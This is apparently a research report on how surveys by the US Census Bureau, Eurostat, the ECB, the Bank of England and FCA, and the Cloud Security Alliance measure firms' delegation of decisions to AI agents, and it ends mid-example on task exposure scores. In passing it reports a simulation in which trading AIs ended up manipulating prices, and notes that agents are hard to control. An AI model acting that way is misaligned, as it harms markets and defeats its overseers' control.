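Some of the most interesting forecasts can't be checked because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. At the end of the old series, about 10% of firms used AI in producing goods or services, and about 14% planned to within six months. That was a bold forecast, since it implied as much growth in six months as in the whole previous year. By spring 2026, the survey was measuring AI use in any business function, which stood at 17% to 20%, and nobody knows how many firms were using AI in production. Most of the 3 to 6 point gap between the forecast and the later figure probably comes from the new wording, so it isn't good evidence that firms underestimated their own use.

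Every forecast made in roughly the last six months of the old question has this problem. A sound test has to treat the old and new series separately, and the new series is short.

This weakens the case that firms have become better forecasters. Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve, and firms may well have learned what AI is useful for, but the broader question may also be easier to answer. A manager can probably predict that staff will still be using a chatbot for emails in six months, but predicting whether AI will be part of the production process is harder. BEA cautions in its summary that confirming the improvement will take a longer series. The latest outcome is not encouraging, since adoption in October 2026 exceeded even the highest expectation from the spring.

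### Reasons for adopting AI and what followed

Highfill and Samuels also tested whether firms got what they wanted from AI. They used the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, which asked firms that had used AI between 2016 and 2018 why they had adopted it. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of processes, upgrade outdated ones, automate workers' tasks, and expand the range of goods or services. Highfill and Samuels then compared how common each reason was in each industry with that industry's later output, productivity, and use of labour and other inputs.

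The clearest link was for expanding the range of products. In industries where this motive was relatively strong, labour productivity later grew faster, as did total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined). Highfill and Samuels also linked uses of AI to more intensive use of research and development.

The results for automation bear more directly on whether firms will delegate work to AI, but they are harder to interpret. In industries where firms more often wanted to automate workers' tasks, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. These industries did use more capital and buy fewer services from other firms. AI may have replaced outside contractors rather than employees, but industry totals cannot confirm this.

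The weak links are unsurprising because few firms used AI at the time. Bonney and colleagues report that 3.2% of firms used it in 2016–18, and that those firms employed 12.6% of workers. Even if AI had cut the need for labour by a tenth at all of them, total labour would have fallen by only about 1.3%, which would be hard to distinguish from the other changes affecting an industry over several years. The test therefore provides little evidence that automation failed. It is also a poor guide to AI agents, because the firms gave their reasons for adopting the AI of 2016 to 2018.

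### The untested forecasts by function

None of these tests covers business functions, although the Census Bureau has collected the forecasts needed for one. In its 2025–26 supplement, it asked firms about their use of AI in each function over the past six months and the next six. In a second round between mid-May and early August 2026, the question about the past six months would have covered almost exactly the period firms had been asked to predict, avoiding the mismatch between two weeks and six months.

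The Census Bureau did not repeat the questions in time to test the forecasts. In September 2026 it was still seeking approval to run the supplement again, according to Learn Laws. If it does so this winter, firms' answers will mostly cover months after the forecast period. They could still show whether the functions that firms named gained users a little later than expected. The Census Bureau also collected expectations for each type of AI in 2023–24, but these were not tested because it dropped the list of types.

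A naive forecast that copies the first round's ranking of functions will be hard to beat when a second round comes. The ranking probably changes slowly, so the copy might be mostly right. Firms would have to show that they can predict the changes, such as IT overtaking sales and marketing. Those two functions were about 2 percentage points apart as a share of all firms, about the same as the average error in the industry forecasts. If firms are no better at predicting use by function, their expectations could easily put the two in the wrong order.

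Even if firms predicted their use of AI perfectly, they might be worse at predicting where they would delegate decisions to it. Buying AI for a department usually takes a budget and some planning, so someone at the firm knows about it months ahead. But an employee can switch an agent to automatic approval in a moment, possibly without planning it.

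## The European Union's survey of enterprises

The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms where they use AI, but its form collects little information about what they let AI decide. The European Union's yearly survey of enterprises comes slightly closer to measuring this, because two of its questions concern AI that automates work or makes decisions. However, it has no questions about what firms expect to do, and its results take months to appear.

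### How the survey works

National statistical offices run the survey with a model questionnaire from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It covers firms with at least 10 workers, counting both employees and self-employed people. In 2025, the offices surveyed 157,000 of about 1.53 million such firms (Eurostat, 2025). About 83% of the 1.53 million had fewer than 50 employees, and only 3% had 250 or more. The published AI adoption rates count each firm equally, so they mostly describe small firms. The American survey also includes businesses with fewer than 10 employees, which make up most American firms, so the two surveys' adoption rates are not directly comparable.

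Ireland's CSO runs a statutory survey, but participation is voluntary in Austria, according to Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in enterprises*. As in the United States, firms interested in AI may be more likely to answer a voluntary survey.

Firms usually answer in the first half of the year. The national offices send only totals to Eurostat in the autumn, and Eurostat aims to publish in December. Without individual firms' answers, Eurostat cannot work out how many of the firms that automate workflows with AI also use AI in accounting. Only the national offices, which hold those answers, could do that.

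### Adoption from 2023 to 2026

About 8% of EU firms used AI in 2023, according to the news site TechRound. Eurostat's figures were 13.5% for 2024 and just under 20% for 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The table shows shares for three of the most common technologies. The 2024 shares come from EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, and the 2025 shares come from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The 2023 shares are calculated from the growth EU Reporter gives.

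| Share of all EU firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 8% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Analysing written language | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Generating written or spoken language | 2.1% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| Recognising speech | 2.6% | 4.8% | 7.2% |

Another 2025 item, generating pictures, video or audio, came second at 9.5%. Spain's 2024 results don't include it, so Eurostat probably added it in 2025. Firms that used AI only to make pictures may have counted as users for the first time that year, which would explain some of the 6.5-point rise in the overall rate.

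As of early December 2026, Eurostat had not yet published EU-wide results for 2026, but some national offices had. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms used AI, up from 26% a year earlier. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise from 38% to 55%. The EU rate for 2026 will very likely be well above 20%. With growth this fast, the publication delay means that published figures understate current use. At Germany's pace, an eight-month-old figure is about 7 points too low.

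### No question about agents until at least 2028

The European Commission fixes the questions by regulation before each wave. The 2026 list, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025), has eight AI technologies and seven purposes, but no agents. The nearest terms are "chatbots" and "business virtual assistants", which appear as examples. The Irish form defines AI as systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions "with varying levels of autonomy", but it has no question about how autonomous the firm's own systems are.

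The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1566* (2026), which sets the rules for the 2027 survey, does not mention agents either. Unless the Commission amends those rules, the first EU-wide count of agents could come from the 2028 survey, with results around the end of that year. A national statistical office could add its own question sooner.

In 2027 every country must ask about purposes, which was optional in 2026. This should give forecasters a more complete ranking. The Commission has also added an optional question on whether a firm has written instructions or procedures for using AI. The answers won't show whether those documents forbid agents to pay suppliers, for example, or explain how to let them.

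### Advice and automatic action in one item

The first of the two items close to delegation covers "AI technologies automating different workflows or assisting in decision-making". The Commission gives the example of robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks such as copying data from one system to another.

The word "or" puts software that advises people in the same category as software that acts on its own. Suppose two wholesalers use AI to check whether customers are likely to pay. At the first, the software recommends a credit limit and a clerk decides. At the second, the software sets the limit itself and blocks orders above it. Both firms answer "yes", and the first would answer "yes" again next year if it switched to the second one's system. The published share would therefore not change if every advisory system in Europe became automatic, but it could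 double if more firms bought software that only gives advice. This is a worse problem for a forecast about delegation than a biased sample, because even a perfect census of firms would not solve it.

The share of firms that tick this item is also not a reliable upper limit on delegation, because the 2026 list has a separate item for AI that generates text, speech or "programming codes". A firm whose agent writes and runs code might tick only that one.

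TechRound reports that the workflow item was the most common technology in 2023, at 3% of EU firms. By 2025 it was no longer among the top four, so its share was at most 7.2%. Firms' use of technology to analyse and generate language had grown much faster. Some of that growth may come from agents, since they are usually built on language models, but most of it could equally come from chatbots and translation.

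The second item covers AI that lets machines move "via autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings", such as warehouse robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. It measures autonomy fairly directly, because the wording makes clear that the machine decides. But it leaves out agents that act only through software, such as one that deletes a database or wires money. Many of the decisions it does cover have low stakes, such as a robot's choice of path around a pallet, though a self-driving lorry can kill someone.

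### What Spain's breakdown shows

In a detailed breakdown from Spain's statistical institute, INE, 12.38% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI. The breakdown gives 39.00% for the workflow item and 12.29% for self-moving machines. The 39.00% must be a share of the firms that use AI, because only 12.38% of all firms use any. The breakdown comes from the 2024 wave, since INE's *Nuevos usos TIC en las empresas 2024* (2024) shows the same 12.38%, and INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* gives the rounded figure for the first quarter of that year.

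Out of 1,000 Spanish firms, about 124 used AI, 48 used it to automate workflows or assist decisions, and 15 used it in machines that move by themselves. Anywhere from none to all of the 48 could have let software decide. About 25% of all firms with at least 250 employees ticked the workflow item, compared with 3% of those with 10 to 49.

INE also gives the shares for each purpose.

| Purpose | All firms using AI | Those with 10–49 employees | Those with 250 or more | As a share of all firms |
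|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing or sales | 28.9% | 27.4% | 34.8% | 3.6% |
| Administration or management | 28.6% | 27.8% | 37.3% | 3.5% |
| Production or services | 26.9% | 23.0% | 42.0% | 3.3% |
| Research and development | 24.1% | 22.9% | 31.7% | 3.0% |
| IT security | 23.2% | 16.7% | 45.4% | 2.9% |
| Accounting or finance | 19.2% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Logistics | 8.5% | 5.9% | 19.8% | 1.1% |

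Marketing comes first, as in the American survey, but its lead of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful. Among large firms, marketing falls to fourth and IT security rises from fifth to first. This supports the suspicion that marketing leads in the American survey partly because most American firms are tiny. Even at large firms, high use in security does not show delegation, because firms report AI for security whether the software blocks a suspicious login without approval or only alerts an engineer.

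INE also found that only 5.7% of firms using AI, or about 7 in 1,000 of all firms, said they processed data about individuals with it, and 3.2% had some measure to check the results for bias. The first figure looks too low, because nearly 29% of the firms using AI used it for marketing or sales, and the Commission's first example of that purpose is customer profiling. Some respondents probably did not think of their customer records as data about individuals. The figure is therefore weak evidence that few Spanish firms were using AI to make decisions about job applicants or customers in 2024.

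The Spanish results also allow a rough test of prediction. The survey asks firms that do not use AI whether they have ever considered it, and in 2024, 7.4% of Spanish firms said they had. A year later, adoption had risen 8.7 points to 21.1%, according to INE's *Survey on the Use of ICT and e-commerce in enterprises* (2025). Even if all the firms that had considered AI then adopted it, they would account for only 7.4 points of the rise. Sampling error could explain the remaining 1.3 points, but it is unlikely that all of those firms adopted AI, since 79% of them cited a lack of expertise and 49% cited unclear legal consequences. A sizeable part of the growth probably came from firms that had not considered AI a year earlier, or whose respondent did not know that they had.

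### The sectors left out

Eurostat's published AI figures cover sections C to J and L to N of NACE, the EU's classification of industries, and group 95.1, the repair of computers and communication equipment. These industries include manufacturing, construction, retail, transport, hotels, telecommunications and professional services. The figures leave out finance (section K), public administration, education and health.

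Banks, hospitals, universities and public authorities make most of the decisions that the EU's data protection regulators gave as examples of significantly affecting individuals. The survey covers hiring better because firms in every industry hire. It also covers the finance function of a manufacturer or retailer, so its scope includes an agent that pays a factory's suppliers but not one that approves a bank's loans.

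The 2026 wave has almost the same gap, though a revision of NACE has changed the section letters. The required sections are now C to K and M to O. Finance is now section L, which was optional for countries, and the main totals exclude it even where countries surveyed it. A reader who remembers the old letters could easily think that C to K includes finance. The survey still excludes health, education and public administration.

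The Commission tells countries that include finance in the survey to add credit scoring and robo-advisers (software that plans investments) to the examples on the form. Statistics Norway, which takes part although Norway is not in the EU, includes both on its 2026 form, and Statistics Austria lists finance among the industries it surveyed. The Irish form has neither example. For 2027, the Commission no longer lists finance as an option. The EU survey will therefore remain a poor source on lending and insurance decisions, while the Bank of England already asks financial firms how autonomous their AI is.

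### Why the European Central Bank found 70%

The European Central Bank (ECB) asks firms about AI in its Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises. Of more than 5,000 euro-area firms, 70% used AI in the last four months of 2025, but only 7% used it intensively, according to Menzani's article *ECB* in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Eurostat put the share of firms using AI that year at 20%.

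Differences in timing and geography explain only a little of the 50-point gap. Eurostat's data came from roughly half a year earlier, which accounts for about 3 points if the EU's rate kept growing at its recent pace. The euro area is smaller than the EU, but its members had rates far below 70% in Eurostat's survey. In 2025 the rate was 26% in Germany, 21% in Spain and 38% in Finland, one of the leaders.

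The questions are a more likely cause. The ECB's figures distinguish intensive, moderate and sporadic use, so a firm where someone occasionally asks a chatbot for help can answer accurately. Eurostat's survey lists technologies such as "natural language generation", so the same firm has to work out which of them describes a chatbot, and then decide whether an employee's occasional use counts as the firm's. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a symposium of the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that it is also unclear what counts as AI, because so many tools now include it or claim to.

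Weighting may also matter if larger firms count for more in the ECB's figure. In Finland, 83% of firms with at least 100 employees used AI in 2026, compared with 55% of all firms surveyed.

The ECB's figure is probably closer to the share of firms where somebody uses AI, while Eurostat's is probably closer to the share that recognise a specific AI technology in their business. Neither is a good estimate of how many firms use agents. Nine in ten of the firms that reported using AI to the ECB described their use as less than intensive, so a forecast that starts from the ECB's 70% would have to assume much lower shares at the later links of the chain than one that starts from Eurostat's 20%.

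The 7% that use AI intensively may not be the firms closest to delegation. A translation agency whose staff edit AI drafts all day uses AI intensively but delegates no decisions, while a wholesaler with one agent that reorders stock may call its use moderate. Intensive users do seem more committed to AI, since over 84% of them had invested in it, compared with 33% of moderate users. They also differ from typical adopters, because intensive use was more common among small and young firms, whereas large firms adopt AI more often.

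A newer survey for the European Commission included a more direct question about who makes decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the firms surveyed, which were small, medium-sized or slightly larger, used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers organise work or make decisions about staff. Among these users, 47% applied it to customer service, 36% to monitoring performance and 30% to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Most firms said that people still made the decisions, and the survey put full automation at only 2%. Some of this software contains no AI, so the 2% does not measure the use of agents. Still, managers could evidently answer a question about who decides, and Eurostat could ask it for each of its seven purposes.

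## The Bank of England survey that asks how much autonomy agents have

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, directly ask British financial firms what they let AI do without permission. The American and European surveys provide almost no information about this. The Bank and the FCA ran surveys on AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. In 2024 they asked how automated firms' AI was and how important its uses were, and in 2026 they also asked what firms let their agents do.

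### Automation and importance in 2024

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of the firms used AI. The regulators asked firms to count their AI use cases. A bank, for example, might count a fraud detector as one and a document summariser as another.

The survey found some automated decision-making in 55% of all use cases. The Bank describes 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions alone but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. If the Bank's wording is taken literally, that is about 13% of all use cases. Only 2% of use cases made decisions fully autonomously.

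Few of these systems can have been agents. The most common type of model, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, a statistical technique that combines many small decision trees and is often used for scoring and classifying. Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots and agents, made up 10%. Software that blocks suspicious card payments, for example, automates a decision but can't do anything else. The 2024 figures are best read as a baseline for automated decisions in finance generally, from before agents became common.

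Firms also rated the materiality of their use cases, which is the Bank's term for impact. They could consider the amount of money or number of customers involved, how much the model influenced business decisions, and its potential effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. Firms rated 62% of use cases as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. High-materiality uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. Operations and IT had the most uses of low and medium materiality.

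Materiality is closer to a measure of consequential decisions than anything in the American or EU forms, but it measures consequences for the firm. Refusing one person a mortgage hardly affects a bank's solvency, though it may determine where that person lives. The rating also applies to a whole use case, so a firm could reasonably rate a programming assistant as low even if one of its many actions could take down a live system.

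The ranking for foundation models is probably more useful for forecasting agents, because agents run on these large general-purpose models. Foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases in 2024. Operations and IT had the largest share of their high-materiality uses at 25%, ahead of retail banking at 18%. It led because it had around 30% of all foundation-model use cases, though a use there was slightly less likely than average to be highly material. The ranking also rests on few cases, because only 12% of foundation-model uses, or about 2% of all use cases, were highly material.

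The Bank reports automation and materiality separately, so its results don't show how many, if any, of the fully autonomous use cases (2% of the total) were highly material. Firms reported the number of use cases they had at each level of materiality, so even the regulators may be unable to match the two ratings for individual use cases.

### What firms let their agents do in 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within 12 months.

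| What firms let agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

A firm can appear in several rows. The last row, which news reports call broad or high autonomy, represents about two of the 105 firms. If those firms were a random sample, the true share could be roughly 0.2% to 7%. One more firm would have raised the figure by half, so a small change in the next survey won't mean much.

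The widely reported 2% is also a poor guide to how many firms delegate decisions to agents, because broad autonomy is a much stricter test than delegation, which needs only a lack of prior approval. If a firm requires approval for certain actions, its agent presumably takes the others without approval, so at least 22% of firms seem to delegate something to agents. The 46% whose agents execute actions within rules may be delegating too, although some of those agents may wait for an employee's approval. If no firm appeared in more than one of the bottom three rows, those rows would add up to 70%. The share of firms that delegate at least some decisions to agents is therefore somewhere between 22% and 70%.

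Many of those decisions may be trivial. The most widely deployed agents were for coding and general office productivity. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including those that planned to within the next year. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The 9% probably applies to each activity separately, so the share of firms using or planning to use agents for at least one of them could be higher.

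JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the most technically advanced firms, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. One possible reason is a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs that traded with each other could end up manipulating prices without communicating. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes autonomous trading and execution as limited.

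Despite the low figures for trades and payments, the same firms may be delegating consequential work to agents elsewhere. A coding agent with access to a bank's live systems can do a lot of damage without making a payment. Firms seem most careful where an agent would move money or make decisions about customers, and less careful with software work, where the harm is less direct.

### Two figures of 2% that measure different things

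Fully autonomous decision-making made up 2% of use cases in 2024, and 2% of firms reported broadly autonomous agents in 2026. Because these shares measure different things, they don't show whether autonomy changed between the two years.

Suppose 100 firms have ten AI use cases each, and 20 of the 1,000 use cases (2%) are fully autonomous. If those 20 are spread across 20 firms, 20% of firms have an autonomous system, but if they are all in two firms, only 2% do. The 2024 result is compatible with both distributions, so it cannot be used as a baseline for the 2026 figure.

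The subtitle of the Bank's 2024 chart on automation refers to the percentage of firms, while the chart's title and the text refer to use cases. The subtitle is probably a mistake. Even if the 2024 and 2026 figures had the same denominator, they would cover different technology. The 2024 question was about AI of every kind, including fraud models that have approved and declined payments by themselves for years, while the 2026 question was about agents.

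### More systems, mostly in operations and IT

Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from around 22% of use cases in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that no other business area had more than 11%. A prediction in 2024 that operations and IT would stay in the lead would have been right, but would have missed how much the lead grew.

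The share of systems with high materiality fell from 16% to around 7%, although their number rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, since 7% of the new total has to exceed 16% of the old one. A firm with 100 systems, 16 of them highly material, could reach 7% by growing to 257 systems, 18 of them highly material. The number of responding firms rose by about two thirds, so the average firm probably reported more systems, but it may have reported fewer highly material ones.

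The fall could therefore reflect agents spreading quickly through minor tasks, which would fit the growth in operations and IT, rather than firms withdrawing AI from important work. Firms may also count differently now that the regulators' results refer to "systems" instead of "use cases", since a chatbot with 20 uses could count as one system or 20 use cases.

These percentages depend heavily on a few firms. The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. A large bank that listed each of its IT team's small tools separately could noticeably raise the share for operations and IT. The figures of 80% with agents and 2% with broad autonomy don't have this problem because they count each firm equally.

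Firms increasingly buy AI from outside suppliers, including for important work. These suppliers provided 17% of systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Their share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53% between 2024 and 2026. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

How well firms understand their AI systems affects how far a forecaster can trust what they report about autonomy. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A supplier could add an agent to software that a bank already uses, or loosen the agent's default settings in an update. The bank might then delegate more without anyone there having decided to, and its next survey answer might not reflect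 the change.

### What firms expected in 2024

The 2024 survey asked firms to look three years ahead, so its forecasts run until late 2027. The 2026 results allow an early check of two of them.

| | 2024 | Expected within three years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| Firms with ten or fewer use cases or systems | 56% | 31% | Almost half |

Adoption reached the expected level a year early. The same thing seems to have happened in the previous round. In 2022, 58% of firms used AI and another 14% planned to, a total of 72%, and the 2024 survey found 75% using it. But the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between rounds. Even if the sample was random, the 2024 figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the close match in both rounds may be partly luck.

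Firms were too optimistic about how quickly they would expand their use. If the share with ten or fewer use cases had fallen steadily from 56% to the expected 31%, it would have been about 39% by 2026, but it was almost 50%. New adopters usually start with a handful of systems, so faster adoption than expected may have kept this share high. The ten largest users may well have expanded faster than they expected, which this measure would not show.

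In 2024, another 36% of firms expected to adopt AI for customer support within three years, the largest planned increase of any use. The closest 2026 result is the 16% that used agents for automated customer communications. The lower figure doesn't show that the forecast failed, because a firm can use an ordinary chatbot or an internal search tool for customer support without deploying an agent.

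There is no forecast of delegation to check. The Bank's summary of the 2024 results does not mention agents, although 80% of respondents to the full survey had them two years later. Firms predicted roughly how many of them would use AI, but the survey contained little sign that they would be using a different kind of AI.

In December 2025, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected early consumer-facing uses of agents to reach the market "in earnest" at the start of 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She was at least partly right, since 16% of firms were using agents to communicate with customers by the autumn. The article also reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of all financial services firms would use AI agents by the end of 2026. The survey's 80% figure does not confirm this, because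 it comes from only 105 of the 196 respondents. If none of the other 91 had agents, the overall share would be 43%, and small firms that never answered could bring the true rate well below 40%.

The 2026 survey contains forecasts that a later round could test more cleanly. If the firms that completed the full survey carry out their plans, by autumn 2027 94% of them will have agents and 34% will use agents to communicate with customers, but at most 9% will let agents execute trades.

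### From having agents to trusting them

If other industries resembled British finance, a forecaster could use these results to estimate how much autonomy firms give agents from the share of firms that have them. Of every 80 firms with agents, two gave them broad autonomy, 22 gave them conditional autonomy and 46 let them act within rules. Suppose a survey found that half of retailers had agents. The same ratios would imply that about 1% gave agents broad autonomy, 14% gave them conditional autonomy and 29% let them act within rules. The highest estimate is 23 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same adoption figure.

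The ratios may not carry over to other industries. Under Britain's senior managers regime, the FCA can hold individual bosses at financial firms responsible for wrongdoing, which gives those bosses a personal reason to keep people involved. Retailers have no comparable regime and may let their agents do more. But banks have decades of experience with automated decisions and can afford staff to build controls, so they might be ahead of retailers in using agents safely with little supervision.

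Adoption counts also become less useful as they approach 100%. The share of surveyed firms with agents can rise by at most 20 points, so most further growth in delegation will have to come from firms giving more freedom to agents they already have. A survey that only counts firms with agents would miss nearly all of that growth, and the U.S. Census Bureau and Eurostat do not collect even that count.

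Supervisors expect agents to become more autonomous. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in a speech that relying on human approval for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, notes that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups.

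### Why the Cloud Security Alliance found 93%

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation for IT security professionals, published a survey that seems to contradict the British results. Its press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), reports that 62% of financial organisations had deployed agents and that 93% of these had given them "some form of autonomy". Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, wrote of "some level of autonomy", but its sister publication CIO Dive reported only that 93% of the firms were giving the agents autonomy. A reader who saw only CIO Dive's version could easily conclude that nearly all financial firms with agents let them work unsupervised.

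In the Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), 55% of respondents whose organisations used agents chose limited autonomy, in which AI performs tasks under active human oversight. Another 33% chose conditional autonomy, in which it acts independently in low-risk situations, and 5% chose high autonomy, in which it operates independently even for critical actions. These three groups make up 93%, and the remaining 7% said that humans made all decisions. More than half of the 93% therefore described agents that people actively oversee, which few readers would call autonomous.

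The other large difference is the denominator. The Alliance's autonomy figures are shares of the organisations with agents, while the British figures are shares of all firms that completed the full survey. Multiplying the Alliance's figures by 62% gives them roughly the same denominator as the British ones.

| | Bank of England and FCA, all full responses | Cloud Security Alliance, organisations with agents | Cloud Security Alliance, all respondents |
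|---|---|---|---|
| Has agents | 80% | 100% | 62% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 33% | 20% |
| Broad or high autonomy | 2% | 5% | 3% |

The apparent gap between 2% and 93% shrinks to one between 2% and 3%, and the two surveys also nearly agree on conditional autonomy. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the British regulators define conditional autonomy by the actions that need approval, while the Alliance defines it by the low-risk situations where approval isn't needed. Still, neither survey supports the idea that most financial firms let agents work without supervision.

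The surveys differ much more on what the agents do. Among the organisations in the Alliance's survey that used agents, 63% used them for customer service, 47% for cybersecurity and IT operations, 46% for internal coding, writing and analysis tools, 22% for credit underwriting and 20% for trading. Of all respondents, about 39% used agents for customer service and about 12% for trading. In the British survey, only 16% used agents for customer communications, and no more than 9% even planned to let them execute trades.

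Definitions explain at least part of this. The Alliance counted simple task-oriented bots as agents, and it included chatbots under customer service and algorithmic trading under trading. Banks had chatbots and trading algorithms long before they had agents based on language models. The broad definition probably inflates the figures for customer service and trading more than those for coding, so it changes the ranking of functions as well as the total.

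The sample is different too. Between 15 January and 1 March 2026, the Alliance collected 340 responses from professionals around the world in cloud computing, AI, security, compliance and risk, recruited through its members, partner organisations and industry events. These were individuals, so several could have worked for the same bank, and some worked for cloud providers or regulators. The 5% who reported high autonomy were about ten people. Anjuna, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the report and benefits if readers believe autonomy is spreading faster than controls.

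The Alliance also found that 85% of respondents expected agents to initiate and execute payments for consumers. This is compatible with the British finding that few firms plan to let agents initiate payments within a year, because the Alliance gave no deadline and asked about agents that act for customers, not for the bank. The 85% may well be right eventually, since tools that let agents make financial transactions are already multiplying, but their forecast has no date, so we can't use it to tell which function agents will take on first.

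### Answers from volunteers to their supervisor

The firms in the Bank of England survey are far from typical, even within finance. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares two surveys of the sector. The government's own survey from early 2025 found that 21% of finance and real estate firms used AI, while the Bank and the FCA found about 75% among the firms they surveyed in 2024. Including real estate may lower the first figure, but most of the gap probably comes from differences between the samples. Banks and insurers dominated the 2024 survey, whereas the whole sector includes thousands of small advisers and brokers. If the use of agents followed the same pattern, the 80% would be closer to 22% of all financial firms.

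Another survey, by a Cambridge research centre, found that 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. Estimates of the share of financial firms with agents range from 52% to 80%, depending on the sample and the definition, even without accounting for how much autonomy the agents have.

The British firms also reported on themselves to the regulators who supervise them. A bank has little reason to hide that it uses AI, but it may hesitate to tell its supervisor that an agent acts with little human involvement. A cautious compliance officer may choose the lower of two plausible autonomy categories, which would make the 2% figure too low. The regulators publish only anonymous totals, which protects firms from public embarrassment, but the regulators still see each firm's answers.

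Some firms may not know how much autonomy their agents have in practice. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A firm without monitoring can report the autonomy that its policy allows, but it may have no record of how often employees approve an agent's actions without reading them.

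## Scores of how exposed tasks are to AI

Researchers score a task's exposure to AI by rating the work itself, so the scores don't depend, as surveys do, on what someone at a firm knows about its AI and is willing to report. But the best-known scores measure how much time AI could save, and AI can save a loan officer hours of work while the officer still makes every loan decision.

### How researchers score a task

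*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later scores. It rated 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET on whether a large language model could at least halve the time an average worker needs to do each one equally well. Work counted as equally good if whoever received it would not notice or mind the AI's help.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the raters' instructions |
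|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI does not halve the time | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone halves the time | Applying theory to create new technology |
| E2 | Only extra software built on the model halves the time | Negotiating purchases or contracts |

The raters had a separate label, E3, for tasks that needed image tools, but the researchers counted it as E2. They then added the labels up to an occupation in three ways:

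α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + half the share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Tasks that O*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. The researchers' main score, β, gives half weight to exposure that depends on extra software. The half weight reflects the investment that software requires, but the researchers did not measure that investment.

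Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. They agreed on 81% of ratings for α, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each gave the label E1 to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for α, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters knew language models well but often did not know the occupations.

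### A credit analyst scored by hand

Suppose a credit analyst at a bank has five tasks. The first is shortened from a real O*NET task, and the other four are invented. The labels follow the 2023 instructions.

| Task | Weight | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse credit data and accounts to determine the risk of a loan | 2 (core) | E2 | Needs software that retrieves the applicant's records |
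| Write a report on the application | 2 (core) | E1 | A chatbot can draft it from notes |
| Set the credit limit | 2 (core) | E2 | Software could suggest a limit from the records |
| Answer colleagues' emails about applications | 1 (supplemental) | E1 | A chatbot can draft the replies |
| Visit the applicant's business | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | Someone has to go there |

The weights add up to 8. Tasks labelled E1 have a weight of 3 and tasks labelled E2 have a weight of 4, so:

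α = 3/8 = 0.375

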